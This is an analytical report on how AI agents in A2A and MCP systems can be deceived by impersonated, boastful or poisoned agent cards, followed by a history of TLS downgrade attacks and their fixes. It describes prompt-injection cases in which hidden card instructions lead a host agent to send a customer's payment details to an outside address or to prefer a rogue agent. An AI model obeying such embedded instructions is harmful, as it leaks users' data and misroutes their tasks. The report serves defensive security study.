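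GPT-5.1's customers did nearly the opposite. In one-off markets, experts with no stated objective charged on average 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Their margins were 2 and 1, so they earned more by always delivering the cheap one, and a customer could expect to gain only 1. All the customers still went to them. Experts instructed to maximize their own payoff charged 5 and 9 and attracted no customers, although their margin was 3 on either treatment and honest service would have given customers an average gain of 3. The customers evidently looked at how high the prices were and ignored the experts' incentives. Over 16 rounds of repeated trade, verification still brought little benefit, and when the experts had no stated objective, total income was lower than in markets without verification.

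The theory of provable claims assumes that receivers draw conclusions when a sender withholds evidence it could have shown. Customers like these would not, so a company with something to hide could stay silent and lose little. Liability, which required experts to solve the customer's problem, worked much better in the one-off markets. Every customer took part, whatever objective the researchers gave the experts, though selfish experts still overcharged. Customers did not need to reason about the experts' motives, because the simulation always enforced the rule. Between companies that have never dealt with each other, someone would have to detect a bad translation and make the company responsible pay.

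## What tests of false agent claims have found

An agent can misrepresent itself in three main ways. It can pose as another agent, for example by publishing a near-copy of the Lisbon hotel's agent card. It can overstate its abilities to win work, as when a translation agent advertises legal translation but gets half its contracts wrong. It can also declare only its harmless abilities, as when a booking agent secretly keeps travellers' details for another use. Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models respond to each of these, mostly in small laboratory systems.

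An agent can overstate its capabilities without lying. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that an agent built on a language model can describe itself with complete confidence and be wrong, and that its card then looks the same as a reliable agent's.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested both impersonation and hidden abilities. The benchmark, which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, covers six attacks on A2A systems, two of which concern what an agent claims about itself. The test system came from the A2A project's sample code. A host agent passed the user's request over A2A to three remote agents, and all four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The researchers built travel, healthcare and finance versions by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards.

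### Posing as another agent

To test impersonation, Li and colleagues had a language model write agent cards and make slightly altered copies of each. Another model then saw one genuine card among ten lookalikes and had to choose one. Any choice other than the genuine card counted as a successful attack. The benchmark has 100 such cases per domain. Averaged across five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4), the attack succeeded in 82.0% of travel cases, 81.6% of healthcare cases and 82.8% of finance cases. Grok 4 did best but still failed in some cases.

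A system choosing at random among eleven cards would find the genuine one 9% of the time. The models found it in roughly 18% of cases, about twice as often. Li and colleagues also varied the number of lookalikes and concluded that even a modest increase makes discovery fail almost every time. But random choice alone would produce about two thirds of the rise in failure rate they measured between three and seven lookalikes.

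| Lookalikes beside one genuine card | Lookalike chosen in the test | Lookalike chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (main test, average of five models) | 82% | 91% |

The models also had little information for telling genuine agents from lookalikes. The basic instruction was to find an agent that could do the job, not the genuine one, and the lookalikes offered the same skills. A stricter version was to reject imitations and check signatures and publishers, but the card template has no field for either. Each lookalike differed from the original in one small detail, such as a version number, a single letter or the web address. An odd letter or address might look suspicious, but nobody can tell from the version numbers 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 which card is genuine.

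With most of the lookalikes, the host agent would still have sent its request to the genuine agent, because only one of the nine kinds of alteration the paper lists changes the address. The 82% figure is therefore the rate at which models did not choose the unaltered card. The share of tasks that would have reached an impostor was probably much lower.

The test does support the narrower conclusion that these models could not reliably pick out an original from unsigned near-copies by reading them. This matters because A2A cards need not be signed and spoofing is easy, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025). Li and colleagues repeated the test on the Agent Network Protocol, which uses agent descriptions instead of cards, and the attack succeeded in 98% of cases. Random choice would again fail about 91% of the time, so this result has the same weakness.

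#### What a borrowed name is worth

An agent gains from posing as another only if host agents prefer some identities to others, and two later studies suggest that they do. *DecisionBench* (2026) compares how often models delegate work to other models from the same company with the rate expected by chance. GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI's models 3.65 times as often as chance, though in a sample of only 52, and Gemini 3 Flash chose Google's 1.48 times as often in a sample of 594. Anthropic's models showed no preference for one another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than chance. Some of the preference may be justified, because the comparison with chance ignores how good each candidate is.

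In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used 1,890 tasks in which a host agent could consult four other agents, one of which had a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page. They varied the labels to change which model each agent appeared to be, how advanced it appeared, or whether it appeared to belong to the host's model family. The eight host models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, both from 2026. When the family labels were reversed, host agents obtained the risky agent's response nearly three times as often. Of the three defences tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

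Part of the effect could come from the models behind the labels, because the models and labels change together in the examples the paper prints. Even so, there seems to be little reason for a host agent to rely on a label that anyone can write. Where another agent contradicted the risky response, host agents still acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Kimi K3 did so in 92% of such cases, yet had the lowest harm score of all the systems tested.

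### Overstating abilities to win work

A host agent can choose an agent with exaggerated claims on its card over a better-qualified one. In *Agent In the Middle*, a tester from SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, set up a host agent and four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated messages, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth agent's card contained a claim that it could do everything well and a request that host agents prefer it. The tester asked for the value of a pound in dollars. In its reasoning, the host agent identified the currency converter as the direct match, but it then chose the fourth agent.

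The demonstration used one question and one model, and the winning card combined a boast with an instruction, so it does not show which of them mattered. Researchers have since run larger experiments, mostly on how models choose between tools. A tool's description has the same weakness as an agent card, because the tool's provider writes it and a language model reads it.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that worked identically and edited the description of one. They ran every case in both orders because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. When they added a sentence calling the edited tool the most effective for its purpose and asking models to use it whenever possible, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the unedited tool.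 A combination of edits raised this to more than eleven times.

Other edits affected the two models differently. Saying that a well-known technology company had developed the tool increased GPT-4.1's use of it by 29% to 44% but barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's. To benefit from such edits, a provider would therefore have to know which model it was writing for or add several kinds of claim at once.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in A2A. The researchers gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 flight-booking requests and a set of agent cards. When one description was positive and another of similar length was negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. When the researchers pasted the same description into a card three times, the models chose that card about 90% of the time. Both models were old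 when the study appeared in October 2026.

#### Praise against evidence

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separated the effect of praise from the effects of instructions and facts. Its main experiments tested hypotheses fixed in advance on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model chose between two tools whose listings differed in one respect, such as praise with no checkable content in only one of them. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

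A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative. If agents treat checkable claims and unsupported praise alike, an honest provider gains little from collecting evidence. However, the models could not check the specification during the test, so they had no more evidence for it than for the superlative.

The praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the task. When a tool's listing gave a numerical limit too low for the task, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. In one kind of task, the user needed to handle a 300 MB file and one tool's limit was 5 MB. Nano chose that tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with praise. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had.

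These listings stated their limits truthfully, so a careful reader could have caught every mistake. Putting the limits in separate fields instead of prose, and removing the sales text, raised nano's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. This helps only when the fields are accurate, because even a careful reader can't tell from a listing alone that a translation agent has falsely listed Portuguese.

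Wang also ran a more exploratory experiment on five models, in which the sales text was longer and less carefully controlled. All five preferred the listing with more sales language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected and chose it in 68% of trials, while DeepSeek-V3 chose it in 95%. A warning that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only Claude.

Models also choose unevenly when no provider is trying to influence them. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 1,000 requests, each with five tools that could all do the job. On a measure combining preference for particular tools and for positions in the list, 25% to 38% of choices would have to change to make the selection even. The best predictor of a tool being chosen was how closely its description matched the request, but no feature fully explained the pattern.

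One proposed remedy is to filter out unsuitable tools and choose at random among the rest. This removes most of the reward for sounding better than an equally good rival, but an agent can still gain from a false claim that passes the filter. For example, a translation agent that listed a skill it lacks on its card would get the same share of contracts as each honest competitor.

### When a description acts as an instruction

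A language model typically receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the agent cards together as text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. A sentence in a card can therefore work as a command, whereas a conventional program would read it as data. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction.

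Security researchers call the version that uses agent cards "agent card poisoning." Keysight, which makes network-testing equipment, describes a simulated hotel booking in *Agent Card Poisoning*. The host agent had a tool for sending data to web addresses, and one remote agent's card contained a hidden instruction. The host's language model sent the customer's name, travel dates and payment card details to an outside address, then made the booking as normal. Keysight sells software that simulates this attack and gives no success rate, so its account is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often it does. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) summarizes a separate controlled test by Deshmukh and colleagues, in which manipulated cards redirected host agents to addresses an attacker controlled.

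Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also looked for manipulated cards on the open web. They checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people read all the cards and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent for cryptocurrency analysis, and its marketing text included an instruction for other agents to recommend it first. These counts are weak evidence about false claims of ability, because the readers judged only the text and did not test whether any agent had the abilities listed on its card.

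#### Newer models as card checkers

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues later asked nine models, most of them newer than those in A2ASecBench, to judge whether a card was safe. This is the closest later work to the impersonation test, though it measures detection rather than which agent a host would choose. They took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered versions of each, with changes such as exaggerated claims, misleading skills and deceptive addresses. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 91.0%, and Mistral Nemo, a small open model, detected 33.7%.

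The results were more mixed on the 310 cards from the web. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half the harmless cards, so it would be of little use for automatic screening.

A strong current model that is looking for manipulation is therefore much better at noticing it than the impersonation results might suggest. But it can detect only signs that appear in the text. If an agent's card lists Portuguese contract translation in ordinary words and the agent translates badly, neither the card's text nor a valid signature would reveal the problem.

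### Declaring harmless abilities and having others

A2ASecBench's hidden-ability test, which the paper calls capability cloaking, assumes that an agent has already joined the system with an ordinary-looking card. Li and colleagues placed one such agent among honest ones, gave the system normal tasks, and counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect it. The attack succeeded in every trial in all three domains, and also in every trial on the Agent Network Protocol. Scores on the normal tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

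The success rate was 100% because nothing in the system compared an agent's behaviour with its card. The gap is still real, since the researchers started from the A2A project's own samples, and developers may do the same.

The hidden behaviour was also unusual, because the researchers told the agent to invent its answers, inflate its numbers and label the output as fabricated. The test shows what happens when a remote agent returns bad results, but gives no evidence about an agent that does its job well while secretly doing something else. Scores fell by 20% in travel, 22% in finance and 32% in healthcare. This is roughly what one would expect from bad results, since scores would fall by about a third if one of three remote agents returned nothing useful and the tasks were evenly spread. An agent that hid its extra abilities but still booked the right room might not lower the score.

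SaFo-Lab's later software release, *A2ASecBench*, provides a fairer test. It explicitly tasks a checker with finding mismatches between an agent's card and its behaviour. The test has two versions of 100 cases each. In one, the checker can read the agent's source code, and in the other it can only use the agent's service.

Undisclosed abilities are much easier to find with access to the code. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) uses "skill" in another sense, to mean a package of instructions and code that an agent can install. Its method finds undisclosed behavior by comparing what a package declares with what its code and instructions do. Companies can't use this method on each other's agents through A2A, because opaque execution keeps the code hidden. Testing from outside can reveal a hidden ability only if the agent happens to use it.

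#### The guardrail test

Li and colleagues also tested a commercial-grade defence, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which screens a language model's inputs and outputs. They ran it only against the four attacks that do not involve false claims. It worked best against requests meant to make an agent fetch internal resources, which still succeeded in 23% to 48% of cases. The other three succeeded in 66% to 94% of cases.

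These figures show that the product does not account for how agents work together, but they do not measure its effect on impersonation or hidden abilities. It probably would have had little effect on either, because the researchers placed it between the user and the system, where it had access to the user's requests and the final answers but not to the agent cards or the messages between agents.

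### What a false claim wins directly

An impostor gets the tasks meant for the agent it impersonates and whatever the host agent sends with them. If the traveller's agent mistook another agent for the Lisbon hotel's, the impostor would receive the traveller's name, dates and permission to spend up to €400. It could also send back a false confirmation, and the traveller might not find out until arriving at the hotel.

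An agent that overstates its abilities wins work that should have gone to a better agent. The client gets worse work and shares its data with a company it would not otherwise have chosen. In the SpiderLabs demonstration, the rogue agent received the user's request and could return a false exchange rate, which the user or another program might then act on.

Clients choose an agent for the abilities it declares, so any abilities it hides matter only after it is chosen. With those abilities, the agent can then use the client's data or its own place in the system in ways the client did not consider when choosing.

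In each case, the agent receives only what the host would have given any agent it picked for that job. A false claim to be good at booking hotels does not give the agent access to the traveller's email or bank account. The Keysight simulation went further because the card's hidden instruction made the host agent use one of its own tools, which a claim of ability alone could not have done. The harm from a successful false claim therefore depends largely on what the host sends with the task. For example, a payment permission capped at €400 limits the traveller's loss to €400, while a full card number exposes the card's whole credit limit.

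## How TLS was downgraded and what stopped it

Besides their skills, agents tell each other which protocol versions and protections they support, as A2A and MCP clients do with every request. Web browsers and servers have exchanged such claims since the 1990s through Transport Layer Security (TLS) and its predecessor, SSL. Attackers have repeatedly used this exchange to cause a downgrade, in which the two parties use a weaker version or protection than the strongest one they both support. In these attacks, the browser and server were both honest, but someone on the network between them altered or blocked their messages.

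### What TLS negotiates

Suppose the traveller opens the Lisbon hotel's website over a café's Wi-Fi. Before any page loads, the browser, which is the client, runs a short handshake with the hotel's server to agree on the TLS version, the cipher suite and the key exchange. The cipher suite is a set of algorithms for encrypting data and detecting changes to it. The key exchange is a method of creating a shared secret key over a connection that other people can read. Before TLS 1.3, the name of the cipher suite also specified the key exchange.

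The client's first message lists the options it supports, and the server's reply names its choice. The two sides cannot encrypt these messages with a shared key because they must agree on a method before they can create one. Anyone who controls a router between them, such as one in a café, can therefore read and rewrite both messages.

Much of this history involves a key exchange called Diffie–Hellman, which uses a large prime number p and a base g, both public. The client picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The server picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. With p = 47 and g = 5, a client with a = 7 sends 11, a server with b = 4 sends 14, and both arrive at 24. An eavesdropper who has 47, 5, 11 and 14 still needs a or b to get 24. Trying every power quickly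 finds one of them when p is 47, but no known method can do so in a practical amount of time on today's computers when p is 2,048 bits long and well chosen.

The client cannot tell from the exchange alone whose number it received, so the server signs its part with a long-term private key. The server's certificate ties the matching public key to the hotel's domain.

### SSL 2.0 and the check over the handshake

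*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) dates the design, deployment and deprecation of SSL 2.0 to 1995. That version did not protect the list of ciphers, so an attacker could delete the strong ones from the client's message. The server would then choose from what remained, and neither side would notice.

SSL 3.0, released in 1996, added a check over the whole handshake. Once the two sides share a key, each uses it to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the key can produce. The MAC covers that side's transcript, its record of every handshake message it sent and received. If an attacker has shortened the client's list, the two transcripts differ, the codes do not match, and the connection ends. TLS, which replaced SSL in 1999, kept this check in its "Finished" messages.

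The repair did not help anyone whose software still accepted SSL 2.0. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) reports that 10% of web servers accepted it two decades later.

### Retries with older versions

A server that does not know the client's newest version should reply with an older one, but many servers broke off the connection instead. To keep those sites accessible, browsers would try again and announce an older version as the newest they supported, which is called a fallback. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) describes clients that fell back as far as TLS 1.0 or even SSL 3.0.

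An attacker could trigger a fallback by blocking the first attempts. The transcript check could not detect this, because each attempt is a separate handshake with its own transcript. In the last attempt, the browser itself offered nothing newer than SSL 3.0, the server received that message unaltered, and the codes matched.

The POODLE attack, published in 2014, exploited a flaw in how SSL 3.0 padded data to fill whole encrypted blocks. An attacker who forced a connection down to SSL 3.0 could recover small secrets, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in, even if the browser and server both supported TLS 1.2, whose design did not have this flaw.

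Moeller and Langley's remedy was a signal that a client adds to its first message when it is falling back to an older version. If the server supports a newer version than the client has just offered, it must refuse the connection. Otherwise, the server really is old and the handshake continues. The signal is sent as an entry in the list of cipher suites because old servers already ignore entries they don't recognise. An attacker who deletes the signal changes the transcript, which the older version's own check will detect if that check is sound.

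The signal worked only when both sides had installed it, and Moeller and Langley recommended but did not require that clients use it. They accepted that a client might omit it while a new version was being introduced, when failing to connect could be worse than using the previous version. They strongly recommended it for any fallback to SSL 3.0, because no workaround could repair that version's block encryption. The signal could also cause false alarms, since a browser can't distinguish a dropped Wi-Fi connection from one blocked by an attacker. They advised clients that were refused after such a glitch to retry with their newest version.

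The standard for the fallback signal does not count a version as supported if the server's software includes it but the operator has switched it off, so a server with such a version accepts the fallback. The comparison therefore covers only the versions each side is willing to use. That standard is now obsolete, because the 2021 standard that deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 left clients little to fall back to.

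### Export-grade keys

In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of strong encryption, so SSL and early TLS included "export" cipher suites that limited some key exchanges to keys of at most 512 bits. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) describes these suites as weak by design, strong enough for everyday use but breakable by the government. They were deprecated in 2000, but many servers kept accepting them. This seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested them.

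FREAK, disclosed in March 2015, exploited a bug in browsers and other clients. These clients did not offer export suites, but they accepted a 512-bit key for RSA, another key exchange method, if the server sent one. An attacker could ask the server for export-grade RSA on the client's behalf and then break the short key. Breaking it took several hours on ordinary hardware, but servers typically kept the same key until they restarted, so one broken key could expose many connections.

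Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the bug when they systematically tested popular TLS software in *A Messy State of the Union*. They traced such bugs to code that handled each type of handshake correctly but combined them wrongly, so that it accepted a message belonging to one type in another. Slides published by OSSIR (2015) describe a more extreme case, in which a Java client accepted an unencrypted connection because the other side had left out the messages that should have turned encryption on.

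Logjam followed in May 2015 and did not depend on a bug. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues) describes how export-grade Diffie–Hellman used the same message format as ordinary Diffie–Hellman, but with a prime of at most 512 bits. The server signed the prime and its public number but not the name of the cipher suite, so an attacker could get a signed export-grade message from the server and pass it to a client that had asked for ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The signature was valid, so the client accepted the short prime as the server's choice.

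Most of the work of breaking 512-bit Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime, so after a week of computation for one prime, Adrian and colleagues could break any single exchange that used it in about a minute. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82% used the same prime, which came with the Apache web server, and another 10% shared a second one.

| Weak option | Servers scanned | Share accepting it | Source |
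|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade RSA (FREAK) | Browser-trusted certificates, March 2015 | 37% | OSSIR |
| The same, after disclosure | Browser-trusted certificates, 2015 | 6.5% | OSSIR |
| Export-grade Diffie–Hellman (Logjam) | Browser-trusted certificates, March 2015 | 4.9% | Adrian and colleagues |
| The same | HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, March 2015 | 8.4% | Adrian and colleagues |

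The introduction to the Logjam paper gives 3.4% instead of 4.9% for servers with browser-trusted certificates. The higher figure is probably right, because the paper also reports about 653,000 such servers using the two most common short primes, and those alone are 4.6% of the 14.3 million scanned.

These shares count only servers, but an attack also needed a vulnerable client. FREAK affected far more servers than Logjam but worked only on clients with the bug, while most popular browsers accepted the short primes that Logjam needed. Browser makers responded to Logjam by refusing short primes.

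### Why the transcript check failed

In Logjam, the client's transcript recorded ordinary Diffie–Hellman and the server's recorded the export version. The Finished messages were meant to expose such differences, but the key for computing their codes came from the key exchange that the attacker had broken. The attacker could therefore compute the code that matched the client's transcript.

The check therefore works only if the attacker cannot break the weak option before the handshake ends. If breaking it takes a minute, the attacker can succeed by keeping the client waiting that long, if they are able to, but if it takes a year, the client will have noticed the mismatch and closed the connection long before.

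A signature avoids this problem because the server's signing key existed before the negotiation and does not depend on its outcome. In TLS 1.0 to 1.2, however, the server's signature covered only part of the exchange. Bhargavan and colleagues compared this with SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. When an SSH client logs in with a public key, both sides sign all the messages that determine the choice, and they proved that this prevents downgrades as long as the signatures are sound. They also found new downgrade weaknesses in IKEv2, a standard for virtual private networks, and ZRTP, a standard for internet calls. ZRTP left the version numbers out of the values that the callers compare.

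Signatures have their own weak point because the two sides also negotiate the signature algorithm. TLS 1.2 allowed signatures based on MD5, a hash function for which attackers can find two different inputs with the same output. *No more downgrades*, a talk by Bhargavan, Leurent and colleagues, lists SLOTH, an attack that moved connections to MD5, alongside POODLE, FREAK and Logjam in a "long year" of downgrade attacks.

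### A formal definition

Earlier proofs of TLS's security mostly covered one set of algorithms at a time, or assumed that both sides accepted only secure ones. They could therefore miss attacks in which one side also supported a weak algorithm. Bhargavan and colleagues defined downgrade security to cover this case.

Each party's run of the protocol is a session, π. It starts with a configuration, π.cfg, which contains the options the party is willing to use and its preferences among them, and ends with a mode, π.mode, which is the set of options it actually used. A function, Nego, gives the mode that two configurations should produce when nobody interferes. The session at the other end, π′, is the one that shares π's identifier, which in TLS can be the pair of random values the two sides send. Session π has been downgraded if it completes and

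π.mode ≠ Nego(π.cfg, π′.cfg).

A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing a downgrade for any pair of configurations the protocol is supposed to protect.

Gupta and Rana (2026), in *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment*, use a simpler version that ranks cipher suites by strength. If s* is the strongest suite that both parties support, an attacker A has the advantage

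Adv(A) = Pr[some honest session completes on a suite weaker than s*],

and the protocol is downgrade resilient if this is negligible for every efficient attacker. In other words, no honest session completes on a weaker suite than the best one both parties support. The 2016 definition is stricter in one respect, since it also counts a switch to a different suite of equal strength.

If a browser and a server both support a strong cipher suite and a weak one but end up using the weak one, that is a downgrade. If an attacker cuts the connection, it isn't a downgrade, because no session completed. It also isn't a downgrade if the server's operator has switched off the strong suite, since the weak one is then the best that both are willing to use. The definition covers attacks by a third party on two honest ones, so it doesn't cover a server that hides its support for a protection to get a weaker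 connection.

FREAK violated an even more basic condition, that a party never completes a session in a mode its own configuration rules out. Bhargavan and colleagues call this negotiation correctness. The buggy clients violated it by accepting export-grade keys they had not offered to use.

Protocols differ in which pairs of configurations they protect from downgrade. An SSH client can protect itself by accepting only strong signature algorithms and genuine keys. A TLS 1.2 client that accepted short primes was not guaranteed protection if the server supported weak Diffie–Hellman, even if the client's other options were strong. If both sides accept an option that is completely broken, no cryptographic check can stop an attacker from forcing them to use it.

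### TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 extended the server's signature to cover the full transcript up to that point, including the client's original list and the server's choice. An attacker who alters the list must now forge a signature, and breaking a weak key exchange does not help with that.

Bhargavan and colleagues found that the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 still allowed downgrades. An attacker could push a connection back to TLS 1.2, where the old weaknesses remained, by altering the version or triggering a fallback. The draft also restarted the transcript when the server asked the client to try a different Diffie–Hellman group, so an attacker could sometimes influence the choice of group undetected. In the next draft, the working group kept the transcript going across such requests and had the server indicate the newest version it supports in a value it signs even when using older versions.

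*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, July 2026), an updated standard, gives the current form of this second repair. Every server sends 32 random bytes in its reply. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to use TLS 1.2, it must replace the last eight bytes with a fixed marker, whose first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. A client that offered TLS 1.3 and sees the marker must end the connection, because the server would have chosen TLS 1.3 if the client's offer had arrived intact. A server that supports only TLS 1.2 sends ordinary random bytes, so the client can still connect to it.

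An attacker cannot remove the marker undetected, because in TLS 1.2 the server signs the random bytes that contain it whenever it creates fresh keys for the exchange. With the older static RSA method, the server signs nothing during the handshake, so the marker gives no protection.

TLS 1.3 also has fewer weak options to attack. Its designers removed static RSA, custom Diffie–Hellman groups and all the encryption algorithms they considered outdated. The 2026 standard forbids negotiating SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 or TLS 1.1, and it bans ciphers weaker than 112 bits in every version.

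Browsers had needed fallbacks because some servers broke off the connection at an unfamiliar version number, and another change addressed this. The field that used to hold the client's newest version now always contains the number for TLS 1.2, and the client lists the versions it actually supports in an extension, a part of the message that older servers can ignore. Those servers can therefore answer normally. Rescorla acknowledges that some faulty servers may still require several connection attempts, but recommends against retrying in this way because it is vulnerable to downgrades.

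### When the connection never uses TLS

All these checks depend on a handshake taking place. *Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange* (Kohlweiss, Bhargavan and colleagues) illustrates the everyday form of downgrade with a web address that changes from https to http, which leaves the connection unencrypted.

For many years, when a user typed a bare domain name, the browser tried the unencrypted address first and relied on the site to redirect it to the secure one. An attacker on a café's network could intercept that first request, open a secure connection to the site, and pass the pages back to the user without encryption. The site received a normal secure connection, and the user got the right pages. The browser gave no warning because it had never tried to use TLS. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated a tool for this attack, known as HTTPS stripping, in 2009.

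HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a web standard since 2012, lets a site tell browsers to use only secure connections to its domain for a set period, often a year. The browser accepts the instruction only if it arrives over a secure connection. Until the period ends, the browser changes any unencrypted address for that domain to a secure one before sending anything and does not let the user click past a certificate warning.

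HSTS works because the browser has already stored the site's HTTPS-only policy when it connects, so an attacker can't remove it from the connection. The first visit is unprotected because the browser hasn't received the policy yet. Browser makers protect first visits to some sites by including a list of HTTPS-only domains with the browser, but a site has to apply to be on it.

### The same weaknesses in newer protocols

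Two analyses published in 2026 found the older problems in newer settings. The first concerns the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, and an attacker can record encrypted traffic now to decrypt once such a machine exists. TLS and other protocols therefore offer hybrid key exchange, which combines Diffie–Hellman with a newer method and stays secure as long as either one is unbroken.

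TLS 1.3 protects the choice of a hybrid suite in the same way as any other choice. Gupta and Rana studied what happens when developers use the hybrid method in a small protocol of their own, perhaps for a sensor or another cheap device, and leave out the check on the transcript. In the plain design, the session key depends only on the secrets from the two methods:

K = KDF(K_pq ‖ K_ec).

Both parties join (‖) the quantum-resistant secret K_pq and the Diffie–Hellman secret K_ec, then use KDF, a function that turns secrets into keys, to compute the key. An attacker who deletes the quantum-resistant options from both parties' lists leaves them with Diffie–Hellman alone. Neither notices, because both still compute the same key. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' tests.

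Their repair adds a hash of the transcript, H(τ), and a fixed label, ℓ:

K = KDF(ℓ ‖ K_pq ‖ K_ec ‖ H(τ)).

If an attacker alters the lists, the two sides now derive different keys, so the confirmation code at the end of the handshake fails. The repair needs no extra messages. The researchers estimate that, on a small processor, it adds about 11.8% to the handshake's computation but only 1.5% to its energy use, including the radio. Gupta and Rana present the repair as a direct application of the 2016 work rather than a new technique.

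The repair has the same limit as the Finished check. Gupta and Rana assume that the attacker cannot break the underlying methods, but they also say their result holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. That second claim is too strong, because an attacker who could break Diffie–Hellman during the handshake would know every input to the key and could forge the confirmation code, as in Logjam. The repair does stop an attacker who strips the quantum-resistant option today, hoping to decrypt the recording later, which is the main concern now.

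The second analysis concerns Bitcoin, whose nodes exchanged data without encryption until recently. The newer transport protocol, V2, encrypts connections and has been the default in the main Bitcoin software since April 2024. Some nodes still support only the old protocol, so if a V2 connection closes immediately, the node that opened it tries again without encryption.

Ndolo and Tschorsch (2026) showed in *Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* that an attacker who controls part of the network can cause those closures and so move all of a node's connections to the unencrypted protocol, even when both ends support V2. The attack worked every time in their tests and exploits the same kind of retry that browsers used before POODLE. V2's specification briefly mentions the risk, but its designers chose compatibility to make the network less likely to split into groups that could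 not communicate.

Bitcoin cannot simply copy TLS 1.3's signed transcript, because a node has no way to tell whose signature to expect. Nodes have no certificates and no prior information about one another, so Bitcoin's V2 protocol encrypts connections without establishing who is at the other end.

### Design rules

The most general lesson is to sign every message that affects the choice, using a key that does not depend on the choice. Bhargavan and colleagues found that both SSH and TLS 1.3 get their strong protection this way. This works only if at least one side already knows how to recognise the other's key, which certificates make possible on the web.

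Developers should remove any option that an attacker could break while the handshake is running, because signing does not make a broken option safe. They also need to check the strength of the parameters they receive, not only the name of the option. TLS False Start, a proposal to let clients send data before the handshake had finished, allowed this only with approved cipher suites. But an approved Diffie–Hellman suite could still use a short prime, so a client could send its first data under a key that an attacker could break later.

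A failed connection is poor evidence that the other side runs older software, because an attacker can cause one at will. It is safer to retry with the same protections and, if necessary, drop only the feature that failed. For example, TLS 1.3 lets a returning client send data in its first message, which older servers cannot handle. If the attempt fails for this reason, the client may retry without the early data, but Rescorla advises against also disabling TLS 1.3.

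Protection against downgrades is also easier to design at the start than to add later. One early countermeasure had TLS clients put their newest version number inside an encrypted secret so the server could compare it with the number in the client's first message. But many servers' responses revealed whether the two numbers matched, and attackers could use this to help decrypt other messages.

Each side should decide the minimum protection it will accept before it connects, as a browser with an HSTS policy does. This matters most when the other side says it does not support a protection, since even a signed statement may be false. In that case, a client that needs the protection to be safe should refuse to connect.

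## Downgrades between AI agents

A2A and MCP usually run over TLS, but each also has its own versions and optional protections. Two agents can therefore settle on a weaker version or fewer protections than they both support, even when TLS works correctly. There is no publicly documented case of an attacker causing this between agents in real use. The evidence for the risk comes from the protocols' rules, expert reviews of their design, and laboratory tests.

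### The version and fallback rules

Under A2A, a request without a version header counts as version 0.3. This keeps older clients working, because they don't have to send the header. *adk-server 0.8.4*, a published software library for A2A servers, supports versions 0.3 and 1.0 and follows this rule. A server that supports only version 1.0 must return an error instead. A newer client that leaves out the header therefore gets either the older version or an error.

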